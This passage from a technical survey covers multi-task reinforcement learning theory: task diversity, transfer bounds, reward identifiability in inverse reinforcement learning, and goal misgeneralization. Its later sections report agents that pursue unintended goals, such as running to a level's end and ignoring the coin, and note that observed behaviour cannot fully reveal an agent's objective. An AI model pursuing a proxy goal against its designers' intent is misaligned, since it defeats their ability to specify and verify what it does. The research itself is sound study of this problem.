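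However, if one dataset contains only red observations and another only blue ones, pooling them covers every observation but does not show which red and blue observations belong together. Agarwal and colleagues' impossibility result also applies to these datasets, since recorded data contains no more information than interacting with the tasks would provide.

### Diverse tasks as a substitute for exploration

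The methods that use neither a simulator nor a fixed dataset all rely on bonuses to reach rare states. Many practical agents only add random actions to their current policy, which can take impractically long to find a reward in a single task. Suppose a corridor is 40 steps long, the only reward is at the far end, and an episode has just enough steps to get there. An agent that moves forwards or backwards at random reaches the reward on average once in $2^{40}$ episodes, or about a trillion.

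*Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a diverse set of tasks can remove this problem. Suppose there are 40 tasks, one for each goal position in the corridor. In every episode, whatever the task, the agent picks one of the 40 current policies at random and follows it with occasional random actions. Once the agent has solved the task with the goal at position 10, following that task's policy in the next task often takes it to position 10, where one random step forwards reaches the goal at position 11.

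The agent picks the right policy with probability $1/40$. If it then takes a random action at step $h$ with probability $1/(h+1)$, it reaches the next goal, at position $i$, with probability at least $1/(2i(i+1))$. The expected waiting times add up to at most about 73 million episodes over all 40 tasks. That is still a lot, but the total grows only polynomially with the corridor's length.

For linear MDPs with known features, Xu and colleagues prove a similar result when all tasks have the same dynamics. They call a set of tasks diverse if, for every feature and every step, one task rewards only that feature at that step. Ten features and ten steps require 100 tasks, whereas ten tasks could be enough to make the heads diverse in regression. Together, good policies for the tasks that reward a given step produce all the features at that step. Adding some random actions to these policies makes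 their data cover the features at the next step too.

Diverse rewards can create state coverage, but only if the agent can solve the tasks in some order. In the three-room example, a reward in the third room does not help while the robot keeps failing to open the door, but an extra task that rewards standing at the door might help. The guarantee also requires every feature to be reachable, and it applies to the training tasks, not new ones.

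Xu and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker to cross obstacles. Agents trained on obstacles of medium height mastered an average of 41.6 of 121 test tasks, compared with 28.1 for those trained on low obstacles and 11.5 for those trained on high ones. Medium obstacles also produced more evenly spread features in a trained network. But all three training sets covered a similarly narrow range of heights, so the comparison may reflect difficulty more than diversity.

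### The conditions side by side

| Result | How the new task must relate to the training tasks | What the data must cover | How the agent learns from the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | shared features; evenly spread heads in training | every feature, in the new task's data | simulator, also needed for the new task |
| Cheng and colleagues | fixed mixture of training dynamics | every raw state, in each training task | ordinary episodes |
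| Agarwal and colleagues, exchanged states | combination that can vary with the next state | every feature, in each training task | simulator |
| Agarwal and colleagues, separate exploration | combination that can vary with the next state | every raw state, in each training task | ordinary episodes |
| Sam and colleagues | features in the combined span of the training features | every feature, in each training task's optimal values | simulator |
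| Bose and colleagues | shared features | important states, in the pooled data | fixed datasets |
| Xu and colleagues | no guarantee for new tasks | features that the learned policies reach | ordinary episodes |

A user with good simulators can therefore accept much weaker coverage than one who has only episodes or recordings. Without a simulator, it helps to check whether the training tasks share observations, since a set of tasks with separate observations can fail even when each one is fully explored.

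Recent work has extended the theory to other kinds of shared structure. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the tasks' rewards have a low-rank structure and reports better results than baseline methods in two environments. Lu, Yue and colleagues (2025) analyze nonlinear features in both bandits and MDPs.

### What large multi-task agents show

Deep agents now train on far more tasks than those in the small environments above. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on 200 tasks that included walking, handling objects and arcade games. Their agent, MR.Q, learns features by predicting the next state's features, the reward and whether the episode ends. This resembles how the low-rank methods fit dynamics, but MR.Q does not use its predictions to plan.

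MR.Q was then tested on 28 tasks left out of its training. Before training on these tasks, it had an average normalised score of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for Newt, an agent that plans with a learned model. After 200,000 steps of training on each new task, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt scored 0.55. Most of their final performance therefore came from learning on the new tasks.

These results do not test the coverage conditions. Both agents trained on the same 200 tasks, so the comparison is between learning methods, not sets of tasks. They also adapted by further reinforcement learning instead of fitting a new head on frozen features. To test state coverage, one could keep the tasks fixed and remove all training episodes that enter a chosen region of the state space, then compare performance on new tasks that do and do not depend on that region.

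Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that explaining 95% of the variance in MR.Q's features took 89 and 66 dimensions in two groups of tasks, but only 21 and 15 for a version without the learned encoder. That version's features are the raw state and an embedding of the task's instructions, which is fixed for each task, so its low counts partly follow from its design. The count depends only on the features and the states visited, so it does not show whether the training tasks' heads use all those dimensions, or whether a new task would lead the agent to states outside the data.

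## What a transfer bound says about the objective pursued on a new task

An agent can have every feature a new task needs and still pursue the wrong objective (the reward or goal its behaviour serves). For example, a kitchen robot might recognise every object and still put the good knives in the dishwasher because it never learned that its owner washes them by hand. Whether a transfer guarantee helps depends on whether the agent gets its information about the objective from samples of the new task, from training, or from an instruction.

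### Samples from the new task carry the objective

Diverse training tasks ensure that some head on the learned features does well on the new task, but the learner needs the $m$ labelled samples from that task to find that head. With $m=0$, the $k/m$ term in Du and colleagues' bound is infinite. Tripuraneni and colleagues' general diversity condition does not remove this need, because it assumes the best possible head for each new task.

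The features support wrong objectives as well as right ones. The factor $w_0^\top C^{-1}w_0$ in the linear bound is the same for $w_0$ and $-w_0$. If $w_0$ rewards a robot for approaching people, $-w_0$ rewards it for avoiding them, and the guarantee is equally good for both.

Suppose the learner knows the features exactly, the features are uncorrelated with variance one, and the learner must choose a head $v$ before seeing any data. Its excess risk is $\lVert w_0-v\rVert^2$ if the new head is $w_0$ and $\lVert w_0+v\rVert^2$ if the new head is $-w_0$. The average of the two is $\lVert w_0\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2$, so no choice of $v$ does better on average than always predicting zero. With ten features and 100 noisy samples, a fitted head has an excess risk of about 0.1 in either case.

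Greater task diversity makes the features more reliable but makes the average training head $\bar w$ less useful as a default objective. If all training heads have length one and the new task resembles a randomly chosen training task, the expected excess risk of using $\bar w$ is $1-\lVert\bar w\rVert^2$, the total variance of the heads around their average. That variance is at least $\nu$ in each of the $k-1$ directions perpendicular to $\bar w$, so the excess risk is at least $(k-1)\nu$. With ten evenly used features it is at least 0.9, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

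### Agents that receive the reward separately

Some reinforcement learning methods explicitly separate the features from the objective. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) study tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards. The reward at each step is $\langle w,\phi\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features describing the step and $w$ gives the weight of each feature. The agent learns each policy's successor features, which are the total amount of each feature it can expect to collect by following that policy, with later amounts discounted.

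Suppose a policy collects three red objects and one blue object. Without discounting, it earns 2 if red objects are worth 1 and blue ones $-1$, and $-2$ if the values are reversed. Once the agent has $w$, it can evaluate all its stored policies this way and take the action that looks best under any of them.

Barreto and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with three classes of objects, whose values changed at random from task to task. The agent had to estimate each new $w$ from the rewards it received, and it earned more than twice the average reward of an earlier method for reusing policies. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also did well on eight others, but the researchers supplied both the features and the $w$ that selected the target.

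Their bound for a new reward depends on the distance between its $w$ and the nearest $w$ for which the agent has a policy. If $\phi$ and $w$ have length at most one, the loss is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times this distance, plus approximation error, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An agent that has a policy only for one $w$ of length one gets no useful guarantee for $-w$, which is at distance 2, although the two vectors span the same line. With ten features, the agent would need billions of policies to cover every $w$ of length one to within 0.1.

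More recent methods prepare policies for a range of rewards in advance. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning as requiring the agent to return a policy for a new task without further planning or learning. The agent still receives the new task's reward function. The usual procedure, as Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, uses least squares to fit the reward as a weighted sum of the features, then retrieves the policy for those weights. The policy is optimal if the reward lies in the span of the features and training has succeeded.

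If the reward lies outside the span of the features, the fit can reverse the objective. Suppose the only feature is $+1$ in 95 of 100 recorded states, where the reward is 0.1, and $-1$ in the other five, where the reward is 1. The least-squares weight is 0.045, so the five best states get a lower fitted reward than the rest, and an agent that maximises the fitted reward avoids them. Adding a constant feature would make the fit exact.

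Tu and colleagues reduce such errors by choosing head weights that also keep high-reward states ranked above low-reward ones. In one simulated maze task, this raised the success rate from 48.1% to 67.3% with the features and policies unchanged.

### The same objective in a new environment

If the objective stays the same and only the environment changes, the agent can keep the head it learned in training. Covariance dominance with constant $c$ then guarantees, without any samples from the new environment, that the excess risk there is at most $1/c$ times the excess risk in training.

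In a platform game like the one in the CoinRun experiments, the agent should go to a coin that usually lies at the end of the level. At a fork, let $x_1$ be $+1$ if the coin is to the right and $-1$ if it is to the left, and let $x_2$ encode the direction of the level's end in the same way. The correct score for going right is $x_1$. The two features disagree in a fraction $p$ of the training levels, but in the new levels they are independent and disagree half the time.

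A head that tracks the end instead of the coin predicts $x_2$. Its squared error is 4 when the features disagree and zero otherwise, which averages $4p$ in training and 2 in the new levels.

| Share of training levels where coin and end disagree | Training error | Error in the new levels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 2 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | unbounded |

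The ratio is $1/(2p)$. If left and right are equally common for both features, $c$ is exactly $2p$, so this example reaches the limit that covariance dominance sets. At $p=0.02$, a training error of 0.08 is consistent with an agent that goes the wrong way in half of the new levels. A training error of 0.001 would limit the error in the new levels to at most 0.025.

At $p=0$, any head that gives the coin weight $1-a$ and the end weight $a$ fits the training data perfectly, so which one is learned depends on the learning method. Gradient descent from zero gives both features a weight of one half, which leaves the agent undecided whenever they disagree. If the network encodes the end three times as strongly as the coin, the effective weights are 0.9 for the end and 0.1 for the coin, so the agent goes to the end.

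Adding more varied heads does not help. Suppose one training task rewards reaching the coin and another rewards reaching the end. The diversity level $\nu$ is then 0.5, the maximum for two features and heads of length one. But at $p=0$ both tasks have the same label in every level, so the data contain no evidence that there are two features. Moving the coin away from the end would provide the missing evidence, even with only one task.

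The task whose objective the agent will carry over has to include levels where the coin and the end are apart. Suppose they are apart only in a second task, such as predicting an enemy's next move. Training on that task may lead the network to represent them separately, but the coin task's labels still fit every value of $a$. This is less of a problem in ordinary transfer, because samples from the new task determine the head.

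A few training levels that separate the coin from the end can be enough. With 5,000 training levels and noise of variance one, the expected error in the new levels from confusing the two features is about $1/(2p\times 5000)$, where $p$ is the fraction of training levels that separate them. The error is 0.005 if 100 levels do ($p=0.02$) and 0.5 if only one does.

### Learning what instructions mean

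Many agents receive an instruction, such as "bring the red cup", instead of labelled samples, and have to learn which head each instruction selects. Suppose a vector $z$ of $q$ numbers describes the instruction, and the head is $w=Az$, where $A$ is an unknown matrix with $k$ rows. This is the same model as for tasks with adjustable settings. Each training task provides at most one pair of an instruction and a head, however many samples it has, so $T$ tasks determine $A$ only on the span of their $T$ instructions.

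With 20 instruction features and ten tasks, at least ten directions stay free. If $k=5$, even exact knowledge of all five features and all ten training heads leaves at least 50 of the 100 entries in $A$ undetermined. On average, at least half the squared length of a new instruction in a random direction lies in the free directions. The ten heads can still cover the five features evenly, with $\nu$ at its maximum of 0.2.

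For example, suppose no training instruction contains the word "avoid". Then a map from instructions to heads that treats "avoid the vase" as "touch the vase" fits the training data as well as the correct map. To determine $A$ exactly, the learner needs at least $q$ tasks with linearly independent instructions.

Even more tasks are needed if factors missing from the instructions also affect the heads. Each task then acts as one noisy sample in a regression with $q$ unknowns per feature, and the error falls roughly as $q/T$. As with the $1/\sqrt T$ barrier, more samples per task cannot replace more tasks.

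*Using Task Descriptions in Lifelong Machine Learning for Improved Performance and Zero-Shot Transfer* (2017) uses a related linear model for control. The method learns patterns in the task descriptions and matching patterns in the policies. It expresses a new description as a weighted combination of the description patterns, then applies the same weights to the policy patterns. This gives a policy without data from the new task, but it works only if the new task's description and policy are related in the same way as those of the training tasks. *Conditional Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2021) uses information about a task to select the representation itself, which helps when tasks need different features.

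*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) trained small transformers to follow instructions, each of which was to replace one string of letters with another. It varied the number of instructions while keeping the total number of training examples at one million. Models trained on fewer than 300 instructions never learned to follow new ones, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per instruction.

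The kind of instruction mattered too. Models trained only on highly repetitive strings, such as "aaabbbccc", had zero accuracy on less repetitive ones, even with many instructions. Mixing three kinds of restricted strings fixed this when there were more than 500 instructions. In another version, some instructions did not apply to the input, and the model had to return it unchanged. Models trained on only a few instructions learned to ignore the instruction and return every input unchanged.

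Robots can also learn a skill but fail to use it when they should. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which gives 64 possible instructions. Every training set included each object, container and button at least once.

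| Instructions in training | Loss on training instructions | Success on new combinations | Free directions in a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.8% | at least 6 |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 24% | at least 2 |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 82% | possibly none |

The last column applies the linear argument above. Each instruction has twelve zero-one features, but the 64 instructions span only ten dimensions because each includes exactly one object, one container and one button. The robot's network is not linear, so the match with its success rates may be partly coincidental. The failures did not show up in the training loss, which hardly changed.

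After sparse training, one additional demonstration per task raised success on new combinations from 0.4% to 54.7%. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the robot already had most of the skills but could not select them from unfamiliar instructions. They also found that 16 instructions chosen to include every pair of choices worked about as well as all 64. When the correct first container depended on the second one, the training data also had to cover that relationship.

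Compositional structure can greatly reduce the number of training tasks needed. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) studies tasks that consist of a sequence of steps, each with the same number of options. With five steps and ten options per step, there are 100,000 possible tasks, but the paper's theorem requires only 86 random training tasks. The learner still needs demonstrations of the new task to find out which of the 100,000 it is.

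### What competence at many goals implies

Suppose an agent already responds well to many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such an agent must have learned how its environment works. The goal is an input to the agent, such as "reach the door, then the window". The agent achieves every goal of up to $h$ successive sub-goals with probability at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. An observer can then work out the probability $P$ of any transition from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

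$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(h-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For $P=0.3$, $h=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot's wheels slip with an unknown probability. The robot can turn left first to bet on at most $r$ slips in 50 attempts, or turn right first to bet on more than $r$. A competent agent usually picks the more likely bet, so we can estimate roughly how often the wheels slip from the value of $r$ at which its choice changes.

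*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or cannot observe the whole state. The result does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all such goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

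The result concerns what the agent knows, and the same knowledge can be used to pursue many objectives. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective. This includes objectives that nobody intended.

Competence on the goals used in the proof does not ensure competence on others either. Richens and colleagues need only a small set of goals to recover the world model. A robot could achieve all of those goals but respond to every other instruction by going to its charging station. It would have an accurate world model and still pursue the wrong objective on almost every new task. Assuming competence on all goals would exclude this case, but it would also assume the conclusion.

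Diverse goals cannot replace diverse environments. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed environment. For example, an agent may learn to predict two quantities well without learning which one causes the other. That can be enough to plan in the original environment, but not when someone changes one of the quantities directly.

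### How far diversity limits an agent's goal

Still, there is a good case that diversity constrains objectives. Training on diverse tasks prevents failures where the agent lacks a feature the intended objective depends on. A frozen representation also rules out many unintended objectives. If the representation consists of ten accurate linear features of 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, no head can make the agent respond to the other 990 directions. And where the training inputs cover the new environment, low training error limits the agent's mistakes there, so a user who cares only about behaviour there may not need to know anything about the agent's internal goal.

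However, a bound on risk constrains an agent's behaviour without determining its goal. Suppose touching the coin raises a score in every training level. An agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks a higher score then behave identically in those levels, and both have zero risk. They behave differently only in levels where the coin does not raise the score. Covariance dominance fails for those levels because the coin and the score never varied separately in training. Varying them separately would in principle resolve the ambiguity, but a user would have to think of every pair of goals that could be confused in this way in advance.

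Risk is also an average, so a low risk is not enough if rare mistakes are harmful. In the coin game, an excess risk of 0.004 is consistent with going the wrong way in one level out of 1,000.

Observing the agent more closely does not fully solve the problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximises expected utility according to an internal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. They ask which decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment.

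In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Even if the observer knows the results of both treatments in the original patients, those results are consistent with either treatment being better for the new patients. The expected benefit of the second treatment over the first, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, could be anywhere from $-0.4$ to 0.8.

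The range widens if the system pursues a substitute for the intended objective. Suppose that when the intended measure shows a healthy patient, the system's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The second treatment's benefit on the system's own measure could then be anywhere from $-0.64$ to 0.82. If the relationship between the two measures is unknown, the range is from $-1$ to 1, so past behaviour gives no information about the new decision. Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range, and theorems on reward identification describe when such observations determine the objective.

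## Sets of environments that identify a reward, and tests with trained agents

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Observing the agent in several environments can sometimes identify the reward. The field's theorems are the closest counterpart to a diversity condition for objectives, because they state how much the environments must differ before only one reward fits the behaviour.

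### Why one environment leaves many rewards possible

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no decision in any environment. The second can lead to wrong predictions. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x gives a reward, or a square y on the way also gives a smaller one. Adding walls that make the path to x long and the one to y short would reveal which is true.

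Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much stays open. They assume an expert who maximises reward plus $\tau$ times the randomness (entropy) of its choices, so that it takes better actions more often but never rules one out. Suppose the observer knows the environment and the expert's probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of taking each action in each state. Then for any function $v$ of the state, the reward

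$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

explains the behaviour perfectly, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The terms with $v$ pay the agent $v(s)$ for being in a state and charge it the discounted value of $v$ at the next one. Over a whole episode these payments cancel except for the first, which the agent cannot influence. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 unknown values and the behaviour determines only 300 of them, however long the observer watches.

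### Two environments and the rank of a matrix

The amount subtracted for the next state depends on the transition probabilities, so a change to the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment usually alters it in another. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with the same reward identify it up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change that leaves behaviour the same in both environments. Two experts with different discount factors can also be enough, because they weigh the same future rewards differently.

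Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and stack one block of rows per action:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_q} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_q}\end{pmatrix}.$$

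With $|\mathcal S|$ states, each half of the matrix has rank $|\mathcal S|$, and its columns span the reward changes that cannot be detected in one environment. Constant changes lie in the span of both halves, so the whole matrix has rank at most $2|\mathcal S|-1$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank equals $2|\mathcal S|-1$.

A two-state problem from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes a convenient worked case. Picture two rooms, A and B, with two buttons in each, and an expert who receives a reward of 1 for being in B. In the first environment the buttons do nothing, and the next room is A with probability 0.75. In the second, the next room is A with probability 0.25, except that pressing the first button in room A raises this by $\beta$. With $\gamma=0.9$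 the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.325&-0.225&0.775-0.9\beta&-0.675+0.9\beta\\0.325&-0.225&0.775&-0.675\\-0.675&0.775&-0.225&0.325\\-0.675&0.775&-0.225&0.325\end{pmatrix},$$

with one row for each room and button. If $\beta=0$, the rows form two identical pairs and the rank is 2. The buttons then have no effect anywhere, so the expert presses them at random whichever room it prefers. For any $\beta$ above zero the rank is 3, which is $2\times2-1$, and the reward is identifiable.

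Rolland and colleagues found the full rank in all 100 random problems they generated with 18 states and five actions. Some realistic problems never reach it. If the agent's actions don't affect part of the state, such as the weather, observing more experts can't reveal how much the agent values that part.

That gap can be harmless, because an agent that cannot change the weather acts the same either way. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from two environments is guaranteed to give optimal behaviour in a third if and only if observing an expert there would not narrow down the reward further. In a grid with random wind, observing experts under four wind distributions was enough to predict behaviour under others, although the reward remained ambiguous.

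Knowing the reward's features also helps to identify it. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the required 799. When the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known features, data from two experts was enough to identify it exactly.

### How different the environments must be

The rank condition has the same weakness as checking only whether the training heads span the features. In the two-room problem, the rank is 3 even if $\beta$ is 0.01. With $\tau=1$, an expert who likes B presses the first button in room A about 49.8% of the time, and one who likes A presses it about 50.2% of the time. The standard error becomes as small as this deviation from one half only after about 50,000 observed presses in that room.

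An observer with less data could easily infer the true reward with its sign reversed. In a new environment where each button always leads to one particular room, an agent trained on the reversed reward would choose B 29% of the time, while the expert would choose it 71%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with an angle. The changes that go unnoticed in each environment form a subspace, and the two subspaces always share the constants, so the first principal angle between them is zero. The second one, $\theta$, measures how far apart they are otherwise. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the inferred reward, an agent trained on that reward in any new environment loses at most an amount proportional to

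$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)} .$$

Here $\sin^2(\theta/2)$ has the same role as $\nu$ for linear heads. At $\beta=0.01$ the angle is about 0.4 degrees and the factor is about 100,000, compared with 2 at 90 degrees. Cao and colleagues made a similar point earlier about the conditioning of their equations.

The omitted constants are large. For $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards up to $\tau$ in magnitude, one is $e^{20}$, about 500 million, so the bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss. In a simulated grid, the inferred reward transferred better as stronger winds from two directions widened the angle.

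A single environment can be enough if the new one is close to it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a second bound that keeps the loss small when the largest angle between the old and new environments is small.

### Choosing which environments to observe

An observer who can design any environment needs very few to identify the agent's reward. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. Then, in every other state, they let the agent choose between staying and a gamble between those two, and adjust the odds by binary search. Each environment tests all states at once, so about 24 environments are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of 0.001.

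The observer usually has a narrower choice of environments. In a second experiment, the observer could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square had reward 10 and five had reward 1. The observer chose each maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random ways of choosing mazes. With a single maze, the best result had an error above 5.

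*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a transfer guarantee for such a method when rewards are linear in known features. Each environment contributes a matrix that measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there responds to each feature's weight in the reward. The method sums these matrices. After an initial round through all the environments, it requests each demonstration in the environment where the most remains to be learned. The smallest eigenvalue of the sum, over the directions that at least one environment reveals, determines when the estimate is reliable. This eigenvalue corresponds to $T\nu$ because the matrices are summed, not averaged.

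The guaranteed loss then falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that none of the observed environments reveals. More demonstrations do not reduce this term, just as more samples do not reveal a feature that no training head uses.

In simulations with ten environments that differed unevenly, the method received 100 demonstrations and was tested on 1,000 unseen environments. Its worst loss was 0.13 when it actively chose environments from the start, 0.20 when it took them in turn, and 0.24 when it used only one. When all ten differed about equally, active choice made little difference (0.029 against 0.032), but using only one environment was still much worse (0.18).

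### An inferred reward and an acquired one

All these theorems assume that the expert acts almost optimally for one fixed reward and that the observer knows how each environment works. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, allow for imperfect experts, which adds an error term. None of the theorems describes a network that acquires an objective during training. In that case, the developer knows the reward but doesn't know which of the objectives that earn it the network will pursue.

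Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal, even though its training reward was correct. This can happen when two objectives call for the same behaviour in every training situation but different behaviour later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares this ambiguity to the kind that Amin and Singh resolve with new environments.

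### Agents trained where two goals coincide

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, then moved it to random places for testing. The agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin. The training levels were varied enough for the agent to learn to run and jump, but none separated the coin from the end.

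Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it further. This fits the earlier coin calculation, in which a modest number of separating levels is enough. *CoinRun* (2023), which uses the same basic design, trained agents on 100,000 levels, 2% of which would be 2,000.

The same work describes an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins, without reward information, and generalised correctly. Unrewarded levels can't show whether reaching the coin or the end of the level is rewarded, so the choice between them must have come from the algorithm's own assumptions.

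In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was biased towards colour over shape.

Two parts of one CoinRun agent learned different goals. The part that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, while the part that chooses actions moved the agent right. After the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning on such an agent could not assume that one reward explains all of its parts.

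Another maze result fits the arithmetic less well. In training, the cheese that the agent was supposed to find lay somewhere in a region around the upper right corner, and the agent relied on location unless that region was quite large. Even with smaller regions, going to the corner was wrong in many training levels. Part of the explanation may be that the cheese was never far from the corner in training, so going there always brought the agent close to it.

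Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a case where the training data did contain the distinguishing information. An agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept prioritizing shields over apples after the monsters were gone, though shields had never earned it any reward. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this because they included periods without monsters.

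The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as $j+o-6$ by first asking for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. The model could handle expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate $6+2$, it asked what 6 was. The examples were consistent both with asking only for unknown values and with always asking at least one question.

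### Why rare separating levels may not be enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how common separating levels must be. They built three grid mazes, each with a different task for a mouse. In the first, the mouse should reach cheese that is usually in a corner. In the second, it should reach cheese that is usually on a dish. In the third, it should open chests with keys, and training levels usually had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy.

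With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agents pursued the wrong goal unless separating levels made up at least about 10% of the total in the corner and chest mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. Separating levels were freshly generated throughout training, so even a small share kept supplying new evidence. A calculation based only on their number would therefore predict success at much lower shares. Substantially longer training helped only slightly in the dish maze.

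Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the failures to training that stops short of the optimum. If 1% of training levels are separating, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses only about a hundredth as much in training as it would if every level were separating, and training may not remove such a small loss. The earlier coin calculation gives the same kind of ratio, so the results match that part of the theory. But the tenfold difference between the mazes suggests that the share of separating levels alone does not predict when an agent will fail, because the environment and the network's biases also matter.

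### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary to pick training levels so that rare levels have more influence on the agent. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels become common in training.

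To prove the guarantee, note that an agent that sees the whole level could in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore under any later mixture of those levels, however rare the separating levels were in training.

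Picking the levels with the lowest return would not work as well, because the adversary could choose mazes that nobody can solve. Regret is zero in those. (An observer of an expert can still learn from them: the method of Villin and colleagues often chose unsolvable mazes, since aimless wandering shows that the reachable squares are equally rewarding.)

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal when 1% of levels were separating, while ordinary training needed 10%. The strongest version edited existing levels to create similar ones and used exact regret values from a solver. It was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

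Without a solver, the methods had to estimate the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. This failed in the chest maze because the agent rarely did well by chance in separating levels, so its estimated regret in them was small. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

If no separating levels exist at the start, the adversary can't select any, but editing can still succeed if the edits can produce them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The reward must also be correct in these levels, because the adversary can find levels where the agent scores badly but can't check whether the score reflects what the designer wanted.

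Each game-playing agent in these experiments learned one task in many levels. The results therefore show what effect more varied levels can have, but not whether adding tasks would have the same effect.
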